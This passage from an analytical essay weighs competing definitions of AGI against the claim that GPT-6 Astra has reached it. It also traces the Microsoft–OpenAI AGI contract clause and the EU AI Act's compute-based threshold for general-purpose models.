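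Huang had used a definition in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that this definition did not appear in the September post. Between March and September, on an earnings call quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, Huang called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and said it was better to ask whether AI did productive and profitable work. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested \$30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, but because his September post named no standard, readers can't check his claim for themselves.

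Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had set his own standard at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet on ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as saying that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew.

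The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted test, so it sets Astra against a long list of proposals. Here are two of them, with three other well-known definitions:

| Standard | What it requires | Public evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a person in typed conversation | Probably met, judging by earlier GPT models |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown |
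| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | Unclear; GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025 |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Met in one set of games, not shown more widely |
| Marcus and Brundage | Succeeding at eight of ten hard tasks | Not met, according to Marcus |

The charter is hard to apply because nobody has tested Astra on most paid work. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. We don't know how people score on the same tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether Astra outperforms them, though the scores look low for a system that does.

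Astra's most striking result came from ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize declined to endorse the claim. When it released the games, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. That same month, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it. The proof still needed independent review. It may reveal a lot about OpenAI's research, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found the solution.

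Forrester, a consultancy, thinks that critics are moving the goalposts. It notes that Marcus had helped develop the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, and that several of his ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The charge of moving the goalposts is weak, because Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks almost two years before Astra came out. The objection that the tasks are too hard is more serious, because if most educated adults would fail them, a machine's failure can't show that it is below human level.

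Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he would eat his hat if testers didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. They may well find some, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about odd mistakes applies here too. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the magazine that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it also means nobody can show that Astra has fallen short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

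### A contract that depended on the answer

For Microsoft and OpenAI, a great deal of money once depended on the definition of AGI. Under their original partnership, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights to its technology. Microsoft, which had put more than \$13 billion into OpenAI, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

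Suppose OpenAI earned \$50 billion a year and owed a tenth of it to Microsoft until AGI arrived. Declaring AGI four years sooner would save OpenAI \$20 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount, so neither company would be a neutral judge.

Accountants could check whether a system had met the reported definition of AGI as \$100 billion in profit, but that definition measures profit rather than intelligence. A company could earn that much from very good advertising software that did nothing else, and a human-level system would earn nothing if its makers gave it away.

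In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim of AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would go on sharing revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including to models that counted as AGI, so less depended on the panel's verdict. The panel removed the conflict of interest, but it still needed a standard for AGI, and experts who disagreed as much as Chen and Marcus do would have had trouble agreeing on one.

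It never had to decide about Astra. In February 2026 the companies still said that their definition and process were unchanged, according to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the AGI clause's history. In April they agreed new terms. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the clause is gone. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, his statement no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

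The two companies had strong incentives to settle the definition of AGI, and they tried a profit figure and a panel before finally choosing a date. That choice is not necessarily an admission that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, and Amazon planned to invest \$50 billion in it.

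The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies general-purpose AI models without comparing them to people. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

"Significant" and "competently" are no more exact than "human-level". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore added a rule of thumb that a model generally counts if its developers used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetical operations to train it and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took more operations than that. This gives developers a test they can apply to their own models, which a law needs. However, the threshold is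 based on the amount of computation used in training rather than the model's abilities, so a better training method could produce a more capable model that falls below it. Lawmakers accept similar compromises when they set the age of adulthood at 18, although some people mature earlier.

### A blurred line, or several lines

The term "human-level" isn't empty, because people agree on some cases. Nobody in these disputes thinks that a calculator or Deep Blue has reached the human level. Almost everyone would accept that a system had reached it if it met all five standards in the table, except those who, like Feser, don't think performance is what matters.

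Vagueness near a boundary is a better explanation, and it fits Irving's comparison with a destination that people argue about only on arrival, but it can't be the whole explanation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagreed with Marcus about whether AI had arrived in 2023, when the leading model was GPT-4, which scores 27 out of 100 on the definition that Marcus later helped to write. By that measure the destination was still far away. They disagreed because they had different destinations in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the important step was from one task to many, which GPT-4 had clearly taken, while Marcus wanted a system that could reason reliably, which GPT-4 clearly wasn't.

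Most of the disagreement about Astra is of the same kind, and people can clear it up by saying which standard they mean. Some vagueness will remain, and how much depends on the standard. Two people who both accept OpenAI's charter could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work". Marcus and Brundage might dispute whether a system had succeeded at one of their tasks, but once they settled such disputes, they would only have to check whether it had succeeded at eight tasks.
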